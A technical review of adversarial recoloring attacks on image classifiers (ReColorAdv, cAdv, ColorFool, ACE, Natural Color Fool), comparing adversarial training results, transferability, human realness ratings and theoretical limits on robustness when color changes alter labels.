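Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against different attacks, then tested each classifier against all of them. One attack, StAdv, shifts the positions of pixels slightly without changing their colors. They also tested TRADES, a training method that penalizes a network for giving different predictions on an image and its perturbed copy, here with pixel-norm perturbations. The table gives accuracy in percent and uses the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv.

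| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | Pixel-norm | StAdv | ReColorAdv and pixel-norm combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Pixel-norm | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| StAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv and pixel-norm combined | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 |
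| Standard, on grayscale images | 88.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv, on grayscale images | 85.8 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The TRADES row shows that the extra images in the theorem matter in practice. ReColorAdv alone lowered this network's accuracy by 25.2 points, and the pixel-norm attack alone lowered it by 30.8. Even if the two attacks had never succeeded on the same image, 28.4 percent of images would have withstood both. The combined attack left only 22.0 percent, so at least 6 percent of the images withstood each attack alone but not the combination.

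Training on ReColorAdv raised accuracy against it from 3.0 to 45.8 percent but gave almost no protection against other attacks. Pixel-norm training carried over much better. It reached 50.6 percent against ReColorAdv, more than training on ReColorAdv did, and TRADES did better still. If that result were general, someone worried about recoloring would do best to train against small pixel changes rather than color changes, unless the four extra points of clean accuracy from ReColorAdv training mattered more.

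There are good reasons to doubt that this result is general. TRADES may have had the advantage of a larger network, because Laidlaw and Feizi's pictures of attacks on it come from a WideResNet. Their other networks were ResNet-32s, which have only about half a million weights. They started with a network that had received standard training and trained it for 50 more epochs on batches in which half the images were unchanged. The pixel-norm network had the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the ranking, but learning to withstand a flexible recoloring may well take more capacity or more training time.

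The search was probably also too weak. Laidlaw and Feizi used Adam, an optimizer that here moves each parameter by roughly 0.001 per step, so reaching the 0.06 bound takes about 60 of the 100 steps used in training, even if the direction never changes. The network trained on the combined attack learned to withstand a short search but lost much of that robustness against a longer one. It scored 14.9 percent against a 100-step version of that attack, ahead of the pixel-norm network's 12.7, but only 5.2 percent against 300 steps, where the pixel-norm network scored 8.9. The network trained against ReColorAdv also lost accuracy when that attack ran longer, falling from 50.2 percent at 100 steps to 45.8 at 300, so even 45.8 may overstate its robustness.

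### Grayscale conversion

Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks that first convert every image to grayscale, but this hardly helped against color attacks. It raised the undefended network's accuracy under ReColorAdv from 3.0 to 4.1 percent and lowered clean accuracy by four points. With ReColorAdv training, grayscale conversion lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8 to 38.9 percent.

One reason is that ReColorAdv changes lightness as well as color. Another is that it recolors the image before the conversion to grayscale. Suppose a red bird sits in front of green leaves of the same lightness. In grayscale, both are the same gray, so any function applied to the gray image would change both in the same way. But ReColorAdv works on the color image, where it can make the red 6 units lighter and the green 6 units darker. The network's grayscale input then contains an outline that wasn't there before.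 The attacker can weaken an existing outline in the same way.

### Retests with larger networks

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with ResNet-50 (23.5 million weights), training for 100 epochs. They used 10 attack steps in training and 200 in testing. This time, ReColorAdv training defended against recoloring better than pixel-norm training and TRADES did.

Their main interest was a new method, perceptual adversarial training, for which ReColorAdv was an attack not seen in training. The method limits how different the changed image may look, whatever kind of change it is. Nobody can compute human perception exactly, so they used a measure called LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares its internal activations:

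$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations from several layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The search looks for the image with the highest loss within a set distance of the original. In practice, it penalizes images beyond that distance and raises the penalty as the search proceeds. The activations can come from the classifier being trained or from a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the separate network. Its distances had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the various attacks.

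The table shows their results in percent. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 2.4 |
| Pixel-norm | 86.8 | 54.5 | 81.7 | 37.5 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.6 | – | – |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| ReColorAdv, double the bound | 92.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
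| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 45.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 | 40.8 |

Accuracy against ReColorAdv stayed close to the 2019 figure with pixel-norm training but rose 19 points with ReColorAdv training. The larger network and longer schedule evidently helped color training in particular, but Laidlaw and colleagues changed both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

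On CIFAR-10, perceptual training protected against ReColorAdv better than training on ReColorAdv itself, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that a wider range of changes in training helps a network withstand the same attack on new images. To test this, they doubled the usual ReColorAdv bound in training but kept it the same in testing. Accuracy rose to 81.2 percent, well above that of perceptual training. This fits their explanation, but it could also be that a ten-step search misses the worst colors inside the usual bound and a wider bound makes up for it, which is a simpler explanation. On ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv training did far better than perceptual training even at the usual bound.

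Color training also had little effect on clean accuracy. Compared with standard training, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by a point on ImageNet-100. Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy by between 12 and 23 points but gave broad protection, whereas color training gave hardly any protection beyond color. On ImageNet-100, the network trained with ReColorAdv had at most 0.2 percent accuracy against each of the four other kinds of narrow attack in the study.

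Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested ReColorAdv at its original bound on WideResNet-28-10, another large network. They used only 20 attack steps, so their accuracies may be somewhat too high. Pixel-norm training alone gave 56.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in one experiment and 62.5 percent in another that apparently used the same recipe. So repeating a training run can shift the result by more than the five points that separated pixel-norm from ReColorAdv training in 2019.

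Their results also show that a network can gain robustness to recoloring without training on recolored images. Adding a penalty for sensitivity to random pixel noise raised accuracy under ReColorAdv to about 70 percent. Another network, trained on pixel-norm and spatial attacks with a penalty on how much an attack changed its scores, reached 73.6 percent. A network that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs on recolorings alone reached practically the same accuracy, 74.0 percent.

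The network fine-tuned on recolorings had a clean accuracy of 90.6 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the other network. But fine-tuning also undid much of its earlier training, lowering its accuracy against pixel-norm attacks from 31.1 to 25.3 percent and against spatial attacks from 55.9 to 12.8 percent. Mixing earlier attacks into the fine-tuning prevented most of this forgetting but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

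The 2019 ranking probably reflected a small network and a weak search more than anything about color. Training on recolorings makes sense for someone who expects recolorings and little else, and it should use a larger bound than the one the network has to withstand. None of these studies included the obvious baseline of a network trained on random functions from the same grid. Random draws worked well with the color-shift attack. They would probably do less well here, because a random setting of thousands of grid points mostly averages out, but three random curves, one per channel, might be a strong baseline.

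### Which natural changes belong to the family?

Robustness to a whole family of color-mapping functions guarantees robustness to a natural change only if that change belongs to the family. Pixel-aligned pictures taken before and after the change can be used to test this. If two pixels had the same color before and have different colors afterwards, no function of color alone could have made the change, however large the bound. If no such pair exists, the remaining checks are whether the largest color shift is within the bound and whether similar colors moved in similar ways.

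A global tone curve, a change in overall brightness, and a color cast that multiplies each channel by a fixed factor all pass the first part of the test, because each new value depends only on the old one. Whether they pass the second part depends on their size. The evening light in the earlier example shifts the gray wall by about 12 units in U and 21 in V. This is outside ReColorAdv's usual bound, which is 12 units by the scaling formula, but inside the doubled bound. The same light shifts a white wall by about 37 units in V, which is outside both bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network at the doubled bound but tested it only at the usual one, so their 81.2 percent result doesn't cover this cast, or formally even the doubled bound.

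A real change of lamp can also slightly violate the first part. Two paints with different reflectance spectra may have the same RGB values under one lamp and different values under another. Similarly, two overexposed surfaces that both reach 255 in one version of a photo can differ in a version with another white balance. These exceptions are probably minor in most pictures, and a smooth function will still describe most of the change.

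A color-mapping function gives each color a single new value, so it cannot represent a change that treats the same color differently in different parts of an image. Dia and colleagues applied ReColorAdv only in regions where the classifier was uncertain, which no single function can reproduce if the same color occurs both inside and outside those regions. Repainting one of two identical red cars has the same problem, as does a shadow in almost any scene. If half of a gray pavement with a value of 124 falls into shade that halves the light, that half drops to 89, so the function would have to turn 124 into 89 and also leave it at 124.

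## Colorization networks and image filters

ReColorAdv limits how far each color may move and gives all pixels of the same color the same new color. Other attacks set no limit and rely instead on the result looking like an ordinary photo. Some of these can also change pixels of the same color differently, so they can turn a gray wall pink and leave the gray coat in front of it unchanged.

Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) defines them by three conditions: people give the changed image the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different label, and people on average rate it as hardly more modified than untouched photos. The first and third conditions depend on what people see, so every such attack needs a substitute for human judgment.

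### Steering a colorization network

A colorization network adds color to black-and-white photos. Some of these networks accept hints from a user, who might put a red dot on a car to have the whole car painted red. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, turned such a network into an attack called cAdv. It keeps the lightness channel of a photo in Lab, discards the color, and lets an optimizer choose the hints:

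$$\min_{H,\,M}\; J\big(F(C(L, H, M)),\, t\big)$$

Here $L$ is the lightness channel, $H$ the colors of the hints and $M$ a mask that marks where they apply. $C$ is the colorization network, $F$ the classifier, and $J$ a loss that falls as the classifier's prediction moves toward $t$, the wrong label the attacker wants. The colorization network doesn't change. It has learned which colors real objects have and where the boundaries between them lie, which should keep the result plausible.

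Bhattad and colleagues added a further safeguard for things that have only one believable color:

1. Group the photo's pixels into eight clusters by color.
2. Measure how uncertain the colorization network is about each cluster. It is fairly sure that a road is gray, but an umbrella could be almost any color.
3. Place 50 hints with the original colors in the four clusters where the network is most certain.
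4. Adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier predicts the wrong label and its confidence has settled.

The safeguard is loose because the true colors are only a starting point and step 4 can change them. More hints generally kept the colors closer to the original, but using 500 hints made the optimization harder and often gave unrealistic results.

In another version, the optimizer changed the colorization network's weights instead of the hints. The new colors looked wrong, but they were often common in photos of the target class. For example, when a gray road turned blue, the classifier labeled the car on it a tench, a fish. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the target class with the color of its usual background.

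With hints, cAdv produced the chosen wrong label for at least 99.7 percent of images on three standard ImageNet networks. Between 18 and 31 percent of the images made to fool one of these networks also fooled another.

### Different limits for different regions

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, used a segmentation network, which divides a photo into regions and names what each one contains. Their attack works on the two color channels of Lab: $a$, which runs from green to red, and $b$, which runs from blue to yellow. It adds random offsets to both and leaves lightness alone. Four kinds of region have limits, because people notice when their colors are wrong:

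- People keep their original colors.
- Vegetation must end up between green and yellow ($a \le 0$, $b \ge 0$).
- Sky and water must end up between green and blue ($a \le 0$, $b \le 0$).

Everything else may take any color. On trial $n$ of at most $N$, the attack multiplies the offsets by $n/N$, so it tries small changes first. It stops when the predicted label changes. Like the color-shift attack, it needs only the predicted label.

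The limits are crude. An orange sunset has a positive $b$, but every permitted offset pushes it toward blue. Most ImageNet objects fall under "everything else", so a ripe tomato may turn blue.

Keeping lightness fixed avoids the brightness changes that come with hue shifts in HSV, but it works only for colors that a screen can show. For example, adding 100 to $a$ for a light gray wall with a lightness of 90 gives a color that needs more red than RGB allows. Clipping the red channel then lowers the lightness to about 70.

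ColorFool changed the prediction of a standard ResNet-50 on 91.7 percent of ImageNet photos. Without the limits on sensitive regions, it succeeded on 94.8 percent, so the limits lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

### Filter curves

Photo filters can also produce plausible colors, since people are used to seeing filtered photos. Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), which Zhao, Liu and Larson introduced in 2020, optimizes a curve for each color channel. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes the curve as $K$ straight pieces with one parameter each. When every parameter is $1/K$, the filter leaves the image unchanged.

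Each parameter can be read as how much the output rises over its piece of the curve. With four pieces, raising the second parameter from 0.25 to 0.35 and lowering the third from 0.25 to 0.15 changes a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.6. Values below 0.25 or above 0.75 don't change.

The optimizer reduces the correct label's margin over the highest-scoring wrong label, as in ReColorAdv, while a penalty discourages moving the parameters away from $1/K$. ACE is therefore a functional attack, much like the separate RGB curves that Laidlaw and Feizi tried, but with a penalty instead of a bound. It needs no segmentation or colorization network.

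Other filter attacks change different properties. *ALA* (2022) optimizes a lightness curve. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* presents FilterFool, which trains a network to imitate ordinary image processing such as gamma correction. *EdgeFool* (2019) separates a photo into smooth structure and fine detail, then exaggerates the detail while keeping the original colors.

### Colors from real photographs

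Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took plausible colors from ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 kinds of region, such as mountains or cars, they built a library of 20 color distributions. Natural Color Fool (NCF) then works as follows:

1. Segment the image and draw a color distribution from the library for each region.
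2. Combine these into one target distribution, weighted by the area of each region.
3. Recolor the image so that its average color and color spread match the target.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for 50 draws and keep the one with the highest loss.
5. Fine-tune the recoloring with 15 gradient steps.
6. Repeat the whole procedure ten times and keep the worst result.

The recoloring in step 3 is a linear map in Lab:

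$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x\,T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

Here $x$ is the color of a pixel, $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the image's colors, and $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ are those of the target's colors. $T$ is a 3-by-3 matrix, and step 5 may change each of its entries by up to 0.2. With a single channel, $T$ would be the target's standard deviation divided by the image's. If the image has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the target has 60 and 20, then $T$ is 2 and a pixel at 55 moves to 70.

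NCF uses a segmentation network to choose its target, but it then applies the same $T$ to every pixel. $T$ has only twelve numbers, nine in the matrix and three in the new mean, so it can't give the sky and a roof their typical colors independently. If it makes a gray sky bluer, a roof of the same gray turns bluer too. This may be why Fazlija and colleagues found that NCF often puts a conspicuous color over the whole image.

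Even so, the library accounts for most of the attack's success. Images made to fool Inception-v3 also caused VGG-19, which the search never used, to misclassify about 58 percent of photos. Without the library, the search started from the unchanged image, and VGG-19 misclassified 18.6 percent. With no attack, VGG-19 misclassified 11.4 percent.

### How often the attacks succeed

Yuan and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photos. The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong. All the attacks used Inception-v3 to create the images, and the other two networks then classified the same images. The ResNeXt was adversarially trained against pixel noise and has extra layers to remove it.

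| Attack | Inception-v3 (attacked directly) | VGG-19 | ResNeXt, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 11.4 | 19.8 |
| Color shift | 78.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 96.2 | 19.9 | 24.3 |
| cAdv | 99.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 |
| ColorFool | 84.1 | 31.8 | 46.3 |
| ACE | 96.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| NCF | 83.8 | 57.7 | 60.1 |

The attacks that did best against Inception-v3 did worst against the other two networks. ReColorAdv, cAdv and ACE closely follow the gradients of one network, so they can find small changes that affect mainly that network. The cruder attacks, NCF and the color-shift attack, make large changes that affect many networks, so they are the bigger concern when testing a model whose weights are secret.

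Adversarial training against pixel noise made little difference against NCF and ColorFool. Relative to unchanged images, NCF added 46 points of error on VGG-19 and 40 on the ResNeXt, while ColorFool added 20 and 27. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found a similar result when they directly attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after pixel-noise training combined with a modified loss. The success rate of a pixel-noise attack fell from 96.9 to 50.0 percent, while ColorFool's rose from 99.4 to 99.9 percent.

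Converting images to grayscale shows which attacks depend on color alone. The conversion raised VGG-19's error on unattacked images from 11.4 to 26.7 percent. The error on grayscale cAdv images was only about one point higher, at 27.8 percent, as expected because cAdv does not change lightness. NCF changes both color and lightness, and the error on its images was still 37.9 percent after conversion. Grayscale conversion made cAdv more damaging, since VGG-19 made fewer errors on the attacked images in color.

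Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, tested newer attacks that alter images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They created the attack images using a vision transformer, a type of classifier, and tested them against twelve defenses. The average error was 6.9 percent without an attack, 20.1 with cAdv, 21.7 with ColorFool, 31.1 with the color-shift attack and 31.6 with NCF. Their own diffusion attack raised it to 70.2 percent, so the color attacks are no longer the strongest unrestricted attacks.

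But the gap was much smaller on an adversarially trained vision transformer, where the diffusion attack caused 42.1 percent error, the color-shift attack 38.9 and NCF 35.8. Both color attacks caused the most errors on a network designed to rely on shape more than texture (49.6 percent for the color-shift attack and 47.5 for NCF), so training a network to use shape evidently doesn't stop it from using color.

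### Do the images look real?

Many papers on these attacks use automatic scores to measure how natural the images look. One score, NIMA, predicts how highly people would rate a photo's quality. NCF images averaged 4.94, compared with 5.03 for the originals, and ColorFool images scored at least as high as the originals.

Fazlija and colleagues instead used human judgments to evaluate the color-shift attack, cAdv, and NCF, but not ColorFool or ACE. They ran the attacks against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a pixel-norm bound of 4/255. They chose 2,966 ImageNet photos that this network classified correctly with high confidence, usually three per class, and removed photos with watermarks, filters or other visible edits.

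Participants first had to pass a color-vision test and show that they could spot edited photos. Each then rated 50 real images, 50 attacked images and 6 attention checks on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study tested six attacks with 346 participants. Of these, 196 rated images from one of the three color attacks, with 74 for the color-shift attack and 61 for each of the other two.

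| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Largest possible share of attacked images rated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 31% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 11% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 10% |

Fazlija and colleagues report average ratings, not how often people called an image real, so the last column gives upper limits calculated from the averages. For example, the average for cAdv was −1.67, only 0.33 points above the minimum rating of −2. Ratings of +1 or +2 are at least three points above the minimum, so they could make up at most 11 percent of the ratings for cAdv.

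Under the study's preset criterion, an attack was imperceptible if its images scored within 0.2 points of real ones. The gaps were 2.0 to 2.7 points. The study's three diffusion attacks also failed. NCF got the lowest ratings of the six attacks, although it had done well on NIMA.

These conditions made detection easier than it would be in everyday life, because participants were told to look for unnatural colors and half the images they rated had been attacked. The network also classified the original photos easily, so fooling it may have taken larger changes than usual. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that moves an image's colors slightly out of position while leaving its brightness in place, and in most cases people couldn't tell the results from the originals.

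A vision-language model can serve as a cheap first check for modified images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 89 to 95 percent of the color-attack images as modified and 96 percent of the real ones as real, but it flagged only 29 percent of the images from one of the diffusion attacks. Rating a full set of images cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

None of this shows whether recoloring preserves the label. People can tell that a photo of a purple bus has been edited and still recognize the bus. Fazlija and colleagues included an unchanged label in their definition, but they asked participants only whether the images looked modified, not what the images showed.

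Their tests on four other networks, none adversarially trained, give indirect evidence that most of the successful attack images still match their original labels. Only 1.4 percent of the color-shift images, 5.2 percent of the cAdv images and 3.9 percent of the NCF images fooled all four. At least one network classified each of the remaining images correctly, so those images probably still contained enough information to identify the object. However, these were easy photos, and a network can get the label right from the background. For training, it matters more that the label stays correct than that the edit goes unnoticed, so the low realness ratings alone are no reason to reject these images.

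### Could they serve for training?

The comparisons by Yuan, Shahin Shamsabadi, Fazlija, Jiang and their colleagues include no network trained on cAdv, ColorFool, ACE or NCF images. Their adversarially trained networks were trained on pixel-level attacks. The high error rates therefore don't show that networks can't be trained to withstand natural-looking recolorings. The comparisons also don't test whether such training would help against other attacks.

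Computation is the most obvious obstacle. For each image, NCF tries 500 recolorings and takes 150 gradient steps. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this is about 30 times the computation of a ten-step search. cAdv has to run and differentiate both the colorization network and the classifier at every step. Diffusion attacks can be far slower. One in Fazlija and colleagues' study takes about two and a half minutes per image, so a single pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photos would take one graphics processor about six years.

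ACE has few parameters and needs no second network, so it is probably the easiest to train on. But it uses a penalty instead of a bound, so a trainer can't say which recolorings the finished network should withstand. Limiting how far each parameter may move from $1/K$ would solve this, but it would also make ACE an ordinary functional attack. ColorFool defines a family of recolorings through its permitted offsets, but that family depends on how the segmentation network divides each photo. Two evaluators with different segmentation networks would measure robustness to different sets of images.

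Errors in these extra networks would also get into the training data. If the segmentation network labels a face as a wall, ColorFool may turn it green. A colorization network trained on everyday photos is unlikely to produce plausible colors for a microscope image.

Trainers can save compute by keeping the realistic colors and dropping most of the search. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, NCF with a single round of 50 draws and no gradient steps made Inception-v3 fail on 51.6 percent of images, compared with 83.8 percent for the full attack. A trainer could go further and use one random draw per image. This random augmentation adds almost no computation per epoch if the trainer segments the photos once in advance.

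## Deciding how much color change the labels allow

Training against the worst recoloring makes sense only if the correct label stays the same under every change within the bound. Turning a bus blue doesn't change its label, but turning a ripe tomato green does if the classes distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The right bound therefore depends on the classes, and if it is too wide, no classifier can be robust.

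### When one class can turn into another

Consider a railway signal with a single lamp that shows red or green against a black sky. Suppose an attacker may shift the hue by up to 120 degrees, enough to turn a photo $x$ of the red signal into a photo $x'$ of the green one. To be robustly right about $x$, a classifier must answer "red" for every allowed version of $x$, including $x'$. But the correct answer for $x'$ is "green". *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the general rule that any classifier can be robustly right about at most one image of such a pair.

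Let $r$ stand for robust accuracy on a class and $c$ for clean accuracy. If the attack matches every red photo with a different green photo, and these make up the whole green class, then

$$r_{\text{red}} + c_{\text{green}} \le 1$$

Robust accuracy on green signals can't exceed clean accuracy on them, so $r_{\text{red}} + r_{\text{green}} \le 1$ as well. If there are equally many photos of each, average robust accuracy is at most one half, which a classifier can reach by always answering "red".

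Smaller shifts can cause a conflict too, because the attacker may change photos of both classes. If the red lamp has a hue of 0 degrees and the green one 120, shifts of 60 degrees can turn both the same yellow. With a bound between 60 and 120 degrees, a classifier can still get every unchanged photo right, but its robust accuracy is at most one half. From 120 degrees upward, robustness on one class also costs clean accuracy on the other. In general, the bounds $b_A$ and $b_B$ for two classes that differ only in hue must satisfy

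$$b_A + b_B < d_{AB}$$

where $d_{AB}$ is the gap between their nearest members. If the reds range from −10 to 10 degrees and the greens from 110 to 130, the gap is 100 degrees, and a bound shared by both classes must stay below 50.

Often only some of the images conflict. Suppose we can pair a share $q$ of the images in each class with images from the other class so that the attacker can make the two images in each pair identical. The classifier will misclassify at least one image in each pair, so its average robust accuracy is at most $1 - q/2$. With 1,000 photos of ripe tomatoes, 1,000 of unripe ones and 300 such pairs, it will misclassify at least 300 of the 2,000 photos, so its robust accuracy is at most 85 percent. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that, for two classes, the largest possible matching between them determines the lowest achievable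 error.

An average over many classes can hide such a conflict. With $K$ classes of equal size, one conflicting pair lowers the limit by only $q/K$. If two of 102 equally common flower species conflict completely, the limit is still 99 percent. Unequal class sizes also hide conflicts. If nine tomatoes in ten are ripe, a classifier that always predicts "ripe" has 90 percent robust accuracy.

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, ran an experiment close to this limit. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits by both digit and color (red, green or blue), which makes 30 classes. A network that gives the same answer for all three colors can be right about only one of them, so it can score at most 33.3 percent. One such network scored 29.4 percent, while an ordinary network scored 71.6 percent. Networks trained with color jitter (random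 changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) did no better than the network that ignored color.

A worst-case search makes label conflicts far more common in training than random draws do. Suppose half the training photos of the red and green signals are unchanged and the other half have a random hue offset in whole degrees. A lamp with exactly the green signal's hue is then labeled "green" about 360 times as often as "red", so the network can still learn the right answer for unchanged photos. If a worst-case search chooses the offsets instead, and the network can tell the two signals apart, the search will turn red lamps green whenever it can, and lamps with the green hue will be labeled "red" about as often as "green".

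The limit applies only if nothing else in the picture reveals the label. Most traffic lights have red at the top and green at the bottom, so the position of the lit lamp is enough to identify the signal. A uniform hue shift also changes the color of the trees behind the signal, and a classifier could learn to use the trees to undo the shift. A functional attack with a wide enough bound can prevent this by recoloring the lamp without changing the greens of the trees.

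### How much classifiers rely on color

A classifier may use color even where the label doesn't depend on it. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test on ImageNet photos that a network had classified correctly. The researchers rearranged the color channels in two ways, each rotating every hue by a third of the color wheel. After either change, the network misclassified all 31 photos of redbones, a reddish breed of dog. It was also tested on 35 photos of oranges, each changed both ways, and classified only one of the 70 altered images correctly. Zebras were among the least affected classes.

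Turning an orange blue in an image may make its label wrong, but a redbone hound is still a redbone after the same change. If a network misclassifies the blue dog, the error shows that it used coat color, but not whether it needed coat color to identify the breed.

Tests on grayscale photos have a similar weakness. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that removing color lowered the precision of GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet network, by 60 points for fruits, 43 for vegetables and 67 for prepared dishes. GoogLeNet had trained on color photos, so the drop reflects both the missing color information and the network's unfamiliarity with grayscale photos. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used 16 broad categories and reported that three networks lost an average of 4.8 points without color, compared with 1.9 for people.

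A better way to measure how much a task needs color is to train a second network without it. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette did this on six datasets in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024). Without color, error fell slightly on Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds), from 31.5 to 30.4 percent, and on Stanford Cars (car models), from 25.4 to 24.7 percent. It rose by at most 1.1 percentage points on the other four. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) similarly reports that face recognition networks trained on grayscale images did as well as those trained in color.

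Networks trained on color photos still come to depend on color. Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary network had 69.9 percent accuracy on Oxford Pets, but its accuracy averaged 37.6 percent over hue shifts around the whole circle. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) reports that networks consistently did worse on wrongly colored images than on gray ones. Pets and cars are therefore good candidates for training with a wide hue bound, because networks learn to rely on color that the labels hardly need.

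### What color invariance costs on flowers and birds

Color changes most clearly hurt accuracy in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of one photo, and different descriptions to different photos. If the copies differ in color, it learns to leave color out, and a simple classifier later trained on those descriptions can't recover it. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), dropping color changes from this kind of training raised accuracy on Flowers-102, a set of 102 flower species, by 12.75 points.

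Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tried to keep the benefits of color jitter without the loss. They added a training objective in which two copies of a photo counted as a match only if they had received the same color change, so the network had to retain color information. The table compares two of their networks. Both were trained on photos with random color changes and rotations and produced the same number of features, but only one had the color objective.

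| Test | Without color objective | With color objective |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (1,010 species) | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Flowers-102, ten examples per species | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.2% | 79.2% |

Keeping color information helped networks classify species but slightly hurt their classification of general objects. The gain on birds was under a point, surprisingly small for a task where color seems so important. But these networks learned their features from 100 ImageNet classes, not from birds, so other missing details may have held them back more.

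With ordinary supervised training on Flowers-102, Lengyel and colleagues found that color jitter raised clean accuracy from 66.8 to 68.8 percent and average accuracy over all hue shifts from 13.4 to 68.4 percent. Hue shifts therefore barely affected the average accuracy of the network trained with jitter. Flowers-102 is small, so the extra variety in training probably made up for whatever color information the network lost. The labels also pushed the network to find differences in shape and texture, which contrastive training doesn't do.

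### Which classes pay

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) proved that if an augmentation changes the true label of some images but the training label stays the same, a network that fits the training data perfectly must be wrong about those images. They also argue that the safe range for changes such as color jitter differs from class to class.

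Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained an ImageNet network with mild color jitter on half the images. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points and most classes improved, but accuracy fell for a considerable number of classes, and the network more often confused classes that differ in color or texture. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered average accuracy as well.

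Some of the apparent harm comes from the labels. For instance, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and augmentation can make a network predict one instead of the other. Kirichenko and colleagues examined this with random cropping, which keeps only part of each photo. Strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than 4 points for 83 classes. When they accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct, the number of such classes fell to 37.

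### Narrower and class-dependent bounds

The simplest remedy is a narrower range fitted to the data. *Learning Data Augmentation with Online Bilevel Optimization for Image Classification* (2020) compares a preset color jitter, borrowed from CIFAR-10, with color changes adjusted during training to improve validation results. On BACH, a set of breast tissue images, accuracy was 43.9 percent with the preset jitter and 54.6 percent with the learned changes. A worst-case search can't set its own bound this way, because wider bounds give it more ways to raise the loss. The trainer has to choose the bound using separate evidence, for example by showing people recolored images without the originals and asking what they see.

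A single bound for all classes has to suit the two classes that a color change most easily confuses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts*, give the example of the Barberton daisy, which looks like an osteospermum after a hue shift of about 61 degrees in one direction and like a sunflower after the same shift in the other. If daisies and sunflowers share one bound, it must stay below about 30 degrees. A bound for all classes would hold snapdragons to the same limit, although their distinctive shape makes them recognizable in any color.

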